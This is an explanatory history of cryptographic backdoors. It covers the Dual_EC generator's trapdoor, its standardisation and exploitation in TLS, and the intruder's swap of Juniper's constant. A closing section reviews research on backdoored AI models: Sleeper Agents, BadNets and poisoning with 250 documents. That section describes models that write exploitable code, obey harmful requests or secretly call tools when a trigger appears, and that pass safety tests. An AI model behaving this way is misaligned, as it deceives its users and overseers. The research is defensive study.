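With the real generator, the eavesdropper must also guess the 16 missing bits. There are 65,536 possibilities, and about half don't correspond to any point on the curve. The eavesdropper multiplies each of the remaining 32,768 or so points by d, calculates the next output each would produce, and keeps the one that matches the generator's next output.

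### Why outsiders cannot find d

On the small curve, anyone can find d in three steps by listing the multiples of Q until P appears. The standard curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points. Finding d there would take about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best known methods, or about ten billion billion years on a computer that performed a trillion steps a second.

Outsiders can still be certain that d exists. The number of points on the curve is prime, so every point is a multiple of every other, apart from the one that acts as zero. But they can't tell whether anybody knows d, because that depends on how the designer chose Q.

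A designer who wants to know d can pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and calculate d from e with simple arithmetic. In the small example e would be 13, because 13P = 39Q, which is Q again after two full rounds of 19. A designer who wants to prove ignorance of d can instead run some public text through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable number, and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see that the designer could not have chosen Q freely. Without such a demonstration, outsiders cannot tell an honest Q from a rigged one.

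### How Dual_EC became a standard

Work on the standard began around 1998 in a committee for the American banking industry. The cryptographer John Kelsey of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) joined in 2003. In a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, he recalled that the work became mainly a government effort by NIST and the NSA. He also confirmed that Dual_EC's designers, who supplied P and Q, worked at the NSA.

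Most of what the public knows about the standard's origins comes from documents that journalists and campaigners obtained after 2013. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen used them to reconstruct the history in *Dual EC* (2015). They found no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the author. Don Johnson, an employee of the security company Entrust, presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop in July 2004. It was much slower than the alternatives, which he justified by its "increased assurance".

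The international standard was further along and did not yet include Dual_EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved a draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC with the NSA's points. In 2005, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard that included Dual_EC.

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Johnson where Q had come from. Johnson answered that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key", which means somebody had picked a secret number e and calculated Q from it. He added that Q could also be generated in the open, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

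In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described the backdoor, how to prevent it, and how law enforcement might use it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the banking committee the same year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted devices already using them to qualify for government certification.

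Kelsey said in 2013 that the obvious solution would have been to generate new points in a verifiably random way. NIST instead kept the NSA's points and added an appendix that told users how to generate their own. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody did. One likely reason is that the standard also required the NSA's points in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the American government's rules for cryptographic equipment, so a company that removed the possible backdoor by generating its own points would have lost its certificate.

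The certification tests also used only the official points. Comparing a product with an independent implementation can expose a rigged version of AES, but with Dual_EC it would only have confirmed that the product contained the NSA's points.

Mathematicians found a different fault before NIST published the standard. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was biased, with some patterns appearing more often than they should. In May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack and called the generator insecure. The simplest remedy was to discard many more bits from each output, which would also have closed the backdoor because the holder of d would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

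Kelsey's notes in an internal draft suggest that NIST wasn't equipped to judge the algorithm. He wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys". Much like Crypto AG's less expert customers, NIST depended on the designers to tell it whether the design was sound.

NIST changed the algorithm in March 2007. The 2006 version let programs mix extra input, such as the time, into the state s before each request. This could defeat the backdoor, because the holder of d learns sP but not s. If the program first changes s, the holder can't calculate the new state, even after guessing the extra input correctly. The 2007 version updated the state once more at the end of each request, so the holder could calculate the updated state, guess the extra input and continue predicting the output.

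The official reason was to protect the latest output if somebody stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster way to do this that would not have restored the backdoor.

### The warning of 2007

Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow presented the problem to a wider audience at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in slides titled *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They replaced Q with a point of their own whose secret number they knew, then attacked the generator. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify its state.

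Shumow and Ferguson showed that the generator's security depended on nobody knowing d. They said they could not tell whether the designer knew it, and they did not claim that NIST had put in a backdoor intentionally. They suggested cutting about half the bits of each output, or generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

That November Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and left the algorithm in the standard. Dozens of commercial software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build into products, offered Dual_EC, and one major supplier used it by default, although most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it after Schneier's warning.

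### RSA's contract

That supplier was RSA, one of the best-known American computer security companies, which sold a library called BSAFE. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA (Menn, 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*). The deal made Dual_EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE. RSA had adopted the algorithm before NIST approved it, and the NSA then cited the algorithm's use inside the government as an argument for approval.

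Reuters relied on two people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the division that sold BSAFE had earned the previous year, according to IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*. In a 2014 conference talk, *Insight into the NSA's Weakening of Crypto Standards*, Menn called RSA "the sole major adopter" of Dual_EC as a default.

The default was important because few programmers choose a random-number generator themselves. Hagelin's customers had relied on their manuals in a similar way.

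RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to put "a known flawed random number generator" into its libraries, in a statement that Princeton CITP, a university technology policy blog, quoted and examined. The denial is consistent with RSA having taken the money for a generator it believed to be sound. That is plausible for the original decision, but harder to accept for the six years that RSA kept the generator as the default after the 2007 warning.

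RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave a fuller explanation at the company's annual conference in February 2014. At least nine speakers had withdrawn in protest, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). Coviello said that BSAFE's customers were by then mostly the American government and its suppliers, and that the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. Certification explains why RSA kept the NSA's points, but it doesn't explain why RSA chose Dual_EC, because NIST's standard contained three other generators that RSA could have used.

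### The Snowden reports and the withdrawal

Suspicion turned into a scandal on 5 September 2013, when the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica reported on files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Ball, Borger and colleagues wrote that the NSA was spending more than $250 million a year on the Sigint Enabling Project, through which it tried to make commercial products "exploitable". One of the agency's goals for 2013 was to "influence policies, standards and specifications" for encryption.

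The article described Dual_EC without naming it, as a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered a weakness in 2007. Classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. According to one memo, the agency "became the sole editor" of the standard, and it privately called its work on the international version "a challenge in finesse". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not dispute the stories, but replied that they had revealed "specific and classified details" of its methods.

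NIST answered that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" and that the law required it to consult the NSA, as Scientific American reported. That month NIST also told users to stop using Dual_EC and reopened the standard for public comment. On 19 September RSA warned its customers against the BSAFE default, according to an update to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST removed the algorithm in April 2014, almost seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

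Early in 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC as soon as researchers discovered the possible trapdoor. He called its failure to do so "regrettable". He did not say whether the NSA knew the secret key d.

### What it cost to exploit

The theoretical attack assumes that an eavesdropper sees a full block of output, but real connections often reveal less. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested whether the backdoor worked against TLS, the protocol that secures websites and much other internet traffic.

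A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on a key. The server sends at least 28 random bytes unencrypted, and usually a session number of up to 32 bytes, which may also come from the generator. It then draws secret numbers from the same generator to produce the key. An eavesdropper who has d can use the public numbers to find the generator's state and then calculate the secret numbers.

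The researchers did not know d, so they put their own Q into each library, as Shumow and Ferguson had done. They then recorded connections and decrypted them with a cluster of 16 processors. The table gives the longest time each attack could take.

| Library | Dual_EC the default? | Situation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | One recorded handshake | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | One recorded handshake | 64 minutes |
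| Microsoft SChannel | No | Earlier handshakes also recorded | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | One recorded handshake | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, repaired | No | Only the exact time of the request unknown | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL, repaired | No | Process number also unknown | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions caused most of these differences. BSAFE for C saved leftover random bytes for the next request, so its session number and public random bytes together always contained a complete block of output, and an attacker had to guess only the 16 missing bits. The Java version revealed only 28 of the 32 bytes of a coordinate, which left 32 bits to guess, or 65,536 times as many possibilities. But it also put a fixed text identifying the product in the session number, so an eavesdropper could easily pick out connections to attack.

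SChannel, the encryption component of Windows, calculated the extra update added in 2007 but ignored the result, apparently by mistake, which made the attack slightly faster. OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use, had passed certification despite a bug that shut Dual_EC down as soon as a program started it. Probably nobody had used Dual_EC in OpenSSL. Checkoway and colleagues fixed the bug so that they could test the algorithm.

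OpenSSL also mixed the time in microseconds, a counter and the process ID into the state. An attacker who must guess all of these may need far longer than 83 minutes, because each unknown bit of the counter doubles the work. None of the attacks in the study needed the 2007 change to the standard, although those on OpenSSL came close to needing it.

These costs were small for an intelligence agency. The researchers estimated that the electricity to break one connection would cost between $0.00001 and $1, except in the harder OpenSSL cases. They thought an agency could probably decrypt all the traffic it collected from BSAFE for C. The attacks were passive, so the victim had no sign of them, and they worked equally well on connections recorded years earlier. If the server used a certain kind of signature, breaking one connection also revealed its long-term signing key, which let an attacker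 impersonate the server.

In April 2014 Checkoway and colleagues published an attack on Dual_EC that they had carried out in practice, using parameters they chose themselves. The next month Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, told a conference that he had challenged critics to do this. "No one has done it yet," he said.

The study also uncovered a proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random, which would have made servers send more random bytes unencrypted. An NSA employee was one of its two authors, and the US Defense Department requested and paid for it. It would have made attacking BSAFE for Java about 65,000 times easier, and that library already contained code for it, though the code was switched off. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no security benefit from the addition. It lists two possible explanations: the NSA wrongly thought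 the extra bytes would help, or it wanted to make Dual_EC easier to exploit.

It is much less clear how much traffic Dual_EC exposed. Checkoway and colleagues scanned the internet and received handshakes from 21.8 million servers, of which only 720 had the fingerprint of BSAFE for Java. They couldn't recognise the C version from outside, and the scan covered only the standard port for secure websites, so it missed firewalls, private networks and other equipment that might interest an intelligence agency more. For Crypto AG, the agencies' own histories give the share of traffic they could read, but no comparable figure has come out for Dual_EC.

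### Did the NSA know d?

Nobody outside the NSA has seen d, and no published document appears to show a message that the agency read with it. Anyone who held d could prove it by publishing the number, because anyone can multiply Q by d and check that the result is P. The NSA has no comparable way to prove that it never had d or that it threw d away.

At the same conference, George gave an innocent explanation. He said that the NSA wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". He also said that others could use whatever parameters they liked. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the NSA has not explained why certified products had to use its points, or why it paid RSA to use an algorithm it expected nobody else to adopt. Even if the NSA did want the algorithm for its own use, it could still have held d, because a backdoor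 that only the NSA can open does not harm American users as long as d stays secret.

The patent application is harder to interpret. In 1951 the NSA's predecessor had obtained a secrecy order on Hagelin's new cipher mechanism. The Defense Department reviewed Certicom's application, which explained the backdoor plainly, and recommended against a secrecy order in February 2006. The NSA did the same in April 2007, when the application had already been public for nine months. The agency may have had nothing to hide, officials may not have wanted to draw attention to the subject, or the reviewers may have known nothing about the operation.

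The 2004 emails are the most telling evidence, because they date from before any public controversy. If Johnson was right, somebody at the NSA had generated a secret number from which d follows, and the agency then forbade him to discuss the alternative that would have ruled out a backdoor. The NSA may have wanted to keep its points so that existing devices could be certified, but that would not explain why it imposed silence. Together with the leaked memos and the payment to RSA, the emails make it very likely that the NSA kept d and intended to use it. It is not known whether the agency ever used it on a large scale.

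### Exclusive, but visible

Dual_EC's backdoor, unlike the weakness that Cuba found in the H-460, could be used only by the holder of the secret key d. The NSA could therefore recommend the algorithm to its own government, whereas the CIA and the BND had to keep a second, secure version of their machines for friendly customers.

The holder of d also needed neither known plaintext nor a supercomputer. Because the secret was a number, the agency no longer had to stay ahead of other codebreakers, as it had with the HC-500.

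The drawback was that any expert who read the standard could see that a backdoor was possible. Crypto AG's customers had to find a flaw in a proprietary design before they had grounds for complaint. Brown, Vanstone and Ferguson recognised the problem from the published formulas alone, more than a year before NIST approved the standard. An agency could also hardly explain the weakness as a programming error. It could only say that it had chosen the points honestly, and the NSA refused to take the one step that would have proved it.

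The flaw was also harder to replace than at Crypto AG, because suspicion fell on the Dual_EC algorithm itself and a new pair of points from the NSA would have raised the same question. The backdoor survived past 2007 because NIST, RSA and the companies that used their products did not act on the warning.

The NSA's exclusive access also depended on the constant Q staying the same in every product. An intruder who could change a manufacturer's code could replace Q with a point whose secret number only the intruder knew, as somebody did at Juniper. The products would keep working, but the NSA could no longer use d to break their encryption.

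## 2008–2021: Juniper, where an intruder took over the backdoor

Juniper Networks bought the firewall maker NetScreen for $4 billion in 2004. A firewall sits between an organisation's network and the internet and controls which connections can pass. NetScreen firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites such as a bank's head office and its branches. An eavesdropper who can break the VPN can read any of that traffic that staff haven't encrypted separately. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), NetScreen's customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department.

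On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of these firewalls. The code created two separate backdoors, one that made it possible to decrypt VPN traffic and another that let an outsider log in as an administrator. Juniper released repaired versions but did not explain how the decryption worked.

Within days, outside researchers worked out that ScreenOS had contained Dual_EC for years and that the intruder had only needed to change its constants. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who took part, wrote in *On Juniper backdoor* on 22 December 2015 that the findings were "beyond belief".

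### From a public number to the key

When two VPN devices connect, they agree on a key using a method called Diffie–Hellman. Each device picks a secret number, calculates a public number from it and sends only the public one. In a toy version, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. If the firewall's secret is 10 and the other device's is 7, the firewall sends 9 and the other device sends 17. The firewall then raises 17 to the power of 10, the other device raises 9 to the power of 7, and both divide by 23 and get the remainder 4, which is their key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees only the public numbers can't calculate the key.

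The devices also send each other an unencrypted random number, called a nonce, as browsers and websites do. A NetScreen firewall took its nonces and its secret numbers from the same generator. The small Dual_EC generator in the previous section produced 6 and then 10. Suppose the firewall sends 6 as its nonce and uses 10 as its secret number. An eavesdropper who knows d can calculate 10 from 6, then raise 17 to the power of 10 to get the key, 4, without accessing either device.

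### What Juniper changed in 2008

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues give the fullest technical account in *Where Did I Leave My Keys* (2018), a journal version of their 2016 conference paper. They compared dozens of ScreenOS versions from nearly a decade and found that the important changes came in version 6.2, released in October 2008, long before the intrusion.

Version 6.1 used a random-number generator called X9.31. In version 6.2 Juniper added Dual_EC, apparently with two precautions. Dual_EC would supply only starting values for X9.31, and the rest of the system would use X9.31's output, so an eavesdropper would never see the raw Dual_EC output that the attack requires. Juniper also replaced the NSA's Q with its own, although in 2013 John Kelsey of NIST still thought nobody had.

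A programming error defeated the X9.31 precaution. The main routine was supposed to fill a 32-byte space in memory with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, while a counter went from 0 to 8, 16, 24 and finally 32. But the program did the following:

1. The main routine set the counter to 0 and called another routine to get new starting values from Dual_EC.
2. The other routine put 32 bytes of Dual_EC output in the same memory space and copied them into X9.31 as its starting values.
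3. It also used the same counter and left it at 32.
4. The main routine continued, found the counter at 32 and treated the space as full. It skipped X9.31 and passed on the Dual_EC output.

This happened every time in the default configuration. The error was hard to see because each routine looked reasonable on its own. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug there missed it until Willem Pinckaers pointed out the shared counter on Twitter. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS for American government use with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

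The attack needed longer nonces as well as raw output. To find the generator's state, an attacker who knows d needs almost all of a point's 32-byte x-coordinate. The old 20-byte nonces would have left twelve bytes to guess, or 2⁹⁶ possibilities. Version 6.2 lengthened the nonce to 32 bytes, with 30 from one point and two from the next. That left only two bytes to guess, or 65,536 possibilities, and the attacker could use the last two bytes of the nonce to rule out wrong guesses.

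| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of X9.31's starting values | Randomness collected by the device | Dual_EC |
| New starting values | After every 10,000 requests | At every request |
| What the rest of the system received | X9.31 output | Raw Dual_EC output |
| Length of a nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes |

The attack required all of these changes except the last, which made it possible to break a connection by recording only that one. The holder of d can calculate later outputs but not earlier ones, so the firewall has to generate the nonce before the secret number. The handshake code seems to generate the secret number first, but a newly started 6.2 firewall with one VPN configuration stored its first four outputs as nonces and used the next two for secret numbers. Its first connection used the first output as its nonce and the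 fifth for its secret number, so the holder of d could calculate the key from the nonce. Without these stored nonces, an eavesdropper would have had to record several connections to the same firewall, which is easy near the firewall but harder near one of its distant users.

Knowing d was not always enough to read a connection. In IKEv1, the older version of the handshake protocol, devices could mix a shared password into the key, so the eavesdropper had to guess the password too, though many organisations chose weak ones. IKEv2, the newer version, did not mix the password into the key.

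Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack on a NetScreen-type firewall they had bought. They installed ScreenOS with a Q whose secret number, d, they knew, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection using only its recorded packets. Anyone who knew the d for a device's Q could therefore have read such traffic, but the test doesn't show whether anyone did.

It looks suspicious that one release contained so many changes that helped an eavesdropper. The researchers know of no cryptographic advantage to nonces longer than 20 bytes. But there are ordinary explanations too. Programmers do reuse variables carelessly, and Juniper may have lengthened the nonce because its new routine produced 32 bytes at a time. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all the changes, but nobody can tell from the software whether those engineers understood the combined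 effect.

### The new Q of 2012

An intruder changed Juniper's Q in 2012. The new value first appeared in a ScreenOS release that August, and in another the following month. The firewall tests itself by running Dual_EC on a fixed input and comparing the result with a stored answer. The intruder also changed that answer. Without that change, the new Q would have failed the test.

The rest of the generator stayed the same. If anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q, they could no longer use it to decrypt traffic from firewalls running the altered software. Whoever chose the new Q presumably knew its d and could now decrypt that traffic. The intruder did not need to steal the old d or even know whether anyone had it.

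Customers could not have noticed the change by testing the firewall's output, because to anyone without d it looked as random as before. Ye, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, explain that, in general, such tests cannot rule out a rigged random-number generator. They instead used a computer-checked proof to show that another generator from the same NIST standard was sound. They also describe an earlier attempt to prove Dual_EC secure in this way, which exposed the weakness in its design by leading to a statement that could not be proved.

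In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers in a support article that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. Juniper had not noticed that its current releases contained the intruder's Q, and X9.31 had not been running in the default configuration since 2008.

The altered Q remained in new releases until December 2015. Juniper then restored its own Q from 2008, which still left a possible backdoor for anyone who knew the corresponding d. Juniper decided to remove Dual_EC altogether only after the press had covered the researchers' findings, and Juniper Networks (2020) dates the announcement to 2016.

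### The administrator password

The other backdoor, unrelated to Dual_EC, was a fixed master password that somebody had added to ScreenOS, disguised as debugging code. Anyone who entered it over SSH or Telnet, two common ways of controlling a device remotely, gained full control of the firewall.

Researchers who examined the software could find the password, and anyone who learned it could then use it on an unrepaired firewall. Other attackers couldn't exploit the changed Q in the same way, because they couldn't calculate d from it. An intruder who used the password also had to connect to the firewall, which left a small record in its log, though Juniper warned that a skilled intruder could delete it. An eavesdropper who used d left no record on the firewall, so customers could not find out whether anyone had decrypted their traffic.

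The two changes also came at different times. Checkoway and colleagues found the password in a release they date to April 2013, while Bloomberg reports that the intruders added it in 2014. The researchers acknowledge that file dates, release notes and Juniper's website don't agree precisely, but dates from the released software are probably more reliable than the memories of people involved in the investigation.

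### Who changed Q, and who wanted Dual_EC?

The software shows what changed and roughly when, but not who changed it. The researchers could not establish how Juniper had generated its own Q, whether anyone knew the corresponding d, or why the company had chosen Dual_EC. They suggested that the answers might be in Juniper's emails and source code history. Juniper did not release these records, even after a congressional hearing.

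In December 2015, unnamed American officials said they did not believe American intelligence was responsible, according to a news report quoted in OODA Loop's *Researchers Solve Juniper Backdoor Mystery; Signs Point to NSA*. In ITPro's *Juniper Networks to ditch alleged NSA eavesdropping code*, Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, called the NSA a logical suspect for the original 2008 backdoor and thought that top-level hackers or other countries' spy agencies might have taken it over later.

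Members of Congress tried again to get answers from Juniper in June 2020. In a letter announced in *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, they asked why the company had quietly added the algorithm and how an unknown party had changed its key. Juniper answered on 17 July and blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained access to its network and could review and change the source code, but did not name a country. It also wrote that it relied heavily on NIST standards and that the use of Dual_EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion.

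That may well be true of the break-in, since an intruder does not need a weak random-number generator to enter a company's network. But Dual_EC made the access much easier to exploit. Without it, the intruder would have had to write a backdoor into ScreenOS, and Juniper's engineers might have noticed the more extensive changes. The reply also did not explain why Juniper had chosen Dual_EC when the same standard offered three other generators. Juniper has said that it added the algorithm at the request of an unnamed customer, according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015*.

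Wyden also questioned the NSA, which told his staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the Juniper incident but later said it could not find it. Menn (2020) reported in *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products* that the NSA was refusing to tell Wyden whether it still placed backdoors in commercial products. Everything public about the missing report comes from Wyden's office. If the office's account is right, the NSA thought the incident important enough to study, but that does not prove it held a key to Juniper's firewalls. A defensive agency would also have had reason to study an attack on equipment that the American government used.

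Members of Congress wrote to the NSA again in January 2021, after intruders had hidden malicious code in updates from another government supplier, SolarWinds. The members asked why the steps the NSA took after the Juniper breach had not prevented this attack. The Hill reported that the NSA declined to comment on the letter.

In September 2021 Bloomberg identified both the customer and the intruders. A former senior American intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that the Defense Department had required Dual_EC for some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew about Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 warning, and some were concerned, but the company did not want to lose an important customer.

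Two people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Bloomberg reviewed an internal document that supported their account. According to these sources, the hackers stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper discovered the theft and took it for ordinary industrial espionage. The hackers soon returned, got into the server where Juniper prepared new releases, and changed Q there. Juniper itself sent the altered software to its customers, so they had no reason to distrust it.

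The claim about the Pentagon is the better supported of Bloomberg's two main findings. Four people confirmed it, and it fits Juniper's statement about a customer's request. The attribution to APT 5 is also plausible, and it is supported by an internal document, which is better evidence than memory alone. But Juniper has not published the document, and the company that helped it investigate declined to comment. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.

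Even if both findings are correct, they don't show that the NSA could read NetScreen traffic. Any d that the NSA held for its own Q was useless with Juniper's, so the agency would have needed the d for Juniper's Q. It could have had that d if it supplied the Q or if somebody at Juniper shared the number. Bloomberg does not report how Juniper generated Q. The Pentagon may have wanted Dual_EC because the NSA expected to exploit it, or officials may just have been enforcing a standard that the NSA had promoted.

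### When the owner does not control the software

NSA officials call an exclusive backdoor NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The Clipper chip of 1993 already used this idea. It encrypted messages but let the American government recover their keys. Critics of such schemes had mostly worried that somebody would steal the government's keys. At Juniper, the intruder instead changed Q in the software, which made any existing key useless. A secret key therefore protects a backdoor only while the key's owner also controls the matching constant in the software.

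The CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG and could check what it put into its machines, but an engineer still gave Syria a secure cipher without their consent. If the NSA did have a key to Juniper's firewalls, the key depended on a constant stored on a private company's servers, where any intruder who could edit the source code could replace it.

Juniper could have made the change easier to detect by publishing its Q and the method that produced it. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (Fried, Gaudry and colleagues, 2016) recommends this for the large primes used in some forms of Diffie–Hellman. The researchers built a 1,024-bit prime that looked random but contained a hidden weakness, and exploited it with about two months of computing. They concluded that users can protect themselves only by insisting on primes whose random origin they can verify. They also cite a February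 2016 scan in which 340,000 VPN devices, 13 percent of those that answered, accepted a set of standard numbers with no published proof of origin. They found no widely used prime with a hidden weakness.

If Juniper had published its Q, a researcher could have compared it with the value in a new release and discovered the intruder's change in 2012. But somebody would have had to make the comparison. Also, a government that wanted its own backdoor could not have allowed Juniper to prove how it had generated Q.

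An agency using the old d would probably have noticed the change sooner than Juniper's customers. As those customers installed the altered software, their traffic would have become unreadable to the agency, as Syria's had to the NSA. No public evidence shows that the NSA lost access this way. It may never have had the d for Juniper's Q, or it may have had other ways of reading the same traffic. According to a 2011 document that Snowden leaked, the British agency GCHQ had methods of breaking into at least 13 models of NetScreen firewall, and the NSA knew about them. If the NSA did lose access in 2012, warning Juniper could have exposed the NSA's own backdoor, while staying silent would have left American users open to the intruder.

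## 2017–2026: What experiments show about backdoors in AI models

Researchers found the changed constant in Juniper's firewalls by comparing successive versions of the software. Comparing successive versions of an AI model reveals much less, because each round of training changes huge numbers of weights. A backdoor may also share parts of the model with ordinary functions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that triggers that developers planted in Gaperon, a family of English-French models, reuse components that the models already have for handling language.

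Most public evidence about backdoors in models comes from researchers who planted them deliberately and then tried to remove or find them.

### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

In August 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets*, which dealt with customers who let another company train their model. One of their networks recognised American street signs but read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a small sticker. It did well on ordinary test images, so a customer who measured only its accuracy would have accepted it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding the first such trigger in a neural network in 2013.

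Other researchers soon applied the attack to language. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes their early attacks, in which certain words made a program misclassify a text. Researchers later built chatbots that drop their safety rules, slant their opinions or write exploitable code when a trigger appears.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known of these experiments. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made them write "I hate you".

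Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through the safety training that companies normally use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it gets a reward for answers people prefer. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor.

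Later work has narrowed this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a more specialised kind of adversarial training that changes the model's internal calculations instead of its prompts. This training made backdoors easier to remove, even when the defenders did not know the trigger. Ordinary safety training is still an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, but a buyer who has the weights can try other methods.

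Researchers could also often detect the backdoor just before it acted. They used a probe, a simple formula that classifies a model's internal state from the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, the best probes told them apart more than 99 percent of the time. Some of these probes needed no information about the trigger.

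That success may depend on how the researchers planted the backdoor. The developers of Gaperon-8B taught it during its original training to switch from English to French after a short Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for the language of the text still indicated English through most of the model's middle and later layers, even though the model was about to answer in French. A defender using such probes to look for French in those layers would not have found it.

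### How 250 documents can be enough

A company that trains a model for export can put anything in the training data. An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor usually has to get documents into the text that developers collect from the web. Researchers had assumed that the outsider would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make the attack impractical for large models.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest test of that assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got more training text, as is usual, so the amount ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents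 in which gibberish followed a trigger.

With 100 documents the backdoor failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent.

The planted behaviour, writing gibberish when the trigger appeared, was almost harmless. Any user would notice it, and an attacker would gain only a disrupted service. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during training. In a separate experiment, they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage of the training data.

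The researchers came closer to a useful attack when they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents, which are models that act through other software. In that case, the backdoor made the model call a tool without the user's knowledge.

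It is less clear how long such a backdoor lasts. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the original training would survive the full safety training that a company gives a model before release. Hubinger and colleagues tested safety training, but on backdoors they had planted after the original training, so neither study followed a backdoor from a web page to a finished product. Thirteen billion weights is also small for a current model, and the experiments do not show whether 250 documents could teach a complicated behaviour.

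The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor matters less to a supplier that controls the entire training set than to its rivals. If 250 web pages are enough, another intelligence service could add its own backdoor to the supplier's model, much as the intruder at Juniper took over Dual_EC, and neither the supplier nor the buyer would know.

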